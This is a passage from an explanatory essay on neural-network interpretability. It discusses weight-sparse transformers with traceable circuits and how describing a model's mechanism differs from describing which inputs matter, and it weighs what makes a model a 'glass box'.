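Another approach is to train a network that is easier to trace. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small language models in which nearly all the connections are zero. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed every part the model did not need for it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. One circuit closes a quotation in computer code by detecting the opening quotation mark, recording whether it is single or double, and copying that type to the end of the text. This circuit can do the task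 alone, and the model fails at the task when it is removed. However, such models need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the tasks explained so far are very simple.

### Is a mechanism a glass box?

Two programs can compute the same function in different ways. To find out whether an odd number of people voted yes, one program could count the yes votes and check whether the total is odd, while another could flip a switch at every yes. Their importances and dependence functions are identical, because these describe only how the answer depends on the votes. Describing the mechanism distinguishes the programs, which matters to someone who wants to repair one or guess how it might fail.

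Conversely, a complete list of a network's weights describes its mechanism exactly but doesn't show which words matter. Butler and colleagues treat the two accounts as complementary, and suggest finding out which combinations of inputs matter before asking how the model processes them.

A glass box, as defined here, is a model whose form shows which inputs matter and how the output depends on them. The quotation circuit nearly meets this definition for its one task, because anyone who has read it can predict the closing mark for a new line of code. A concept model with complete, leak-free concepts and a simple final step is a glass box from the concepts to the output, but the step from pixels to concepts is still a black box. A graph for the Dallas question is a partial post-hoc explanation of one answer.

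Proponents can fairly reply that a word-by-word account will never be readable for a model that handles whole books, so an explanation has to use other variables, and that experiments like the one with California test an explanation more severely than a plausible heat map does. Sceptics can reply that the names given to those variables need evidence, and that an account that reproduces half of a model's next words leaves out a great deal. The missing half matters more when a model makes decisions about people, because an analyst who has found the Texas features still can't say whether other, unnamed features would change the decision.
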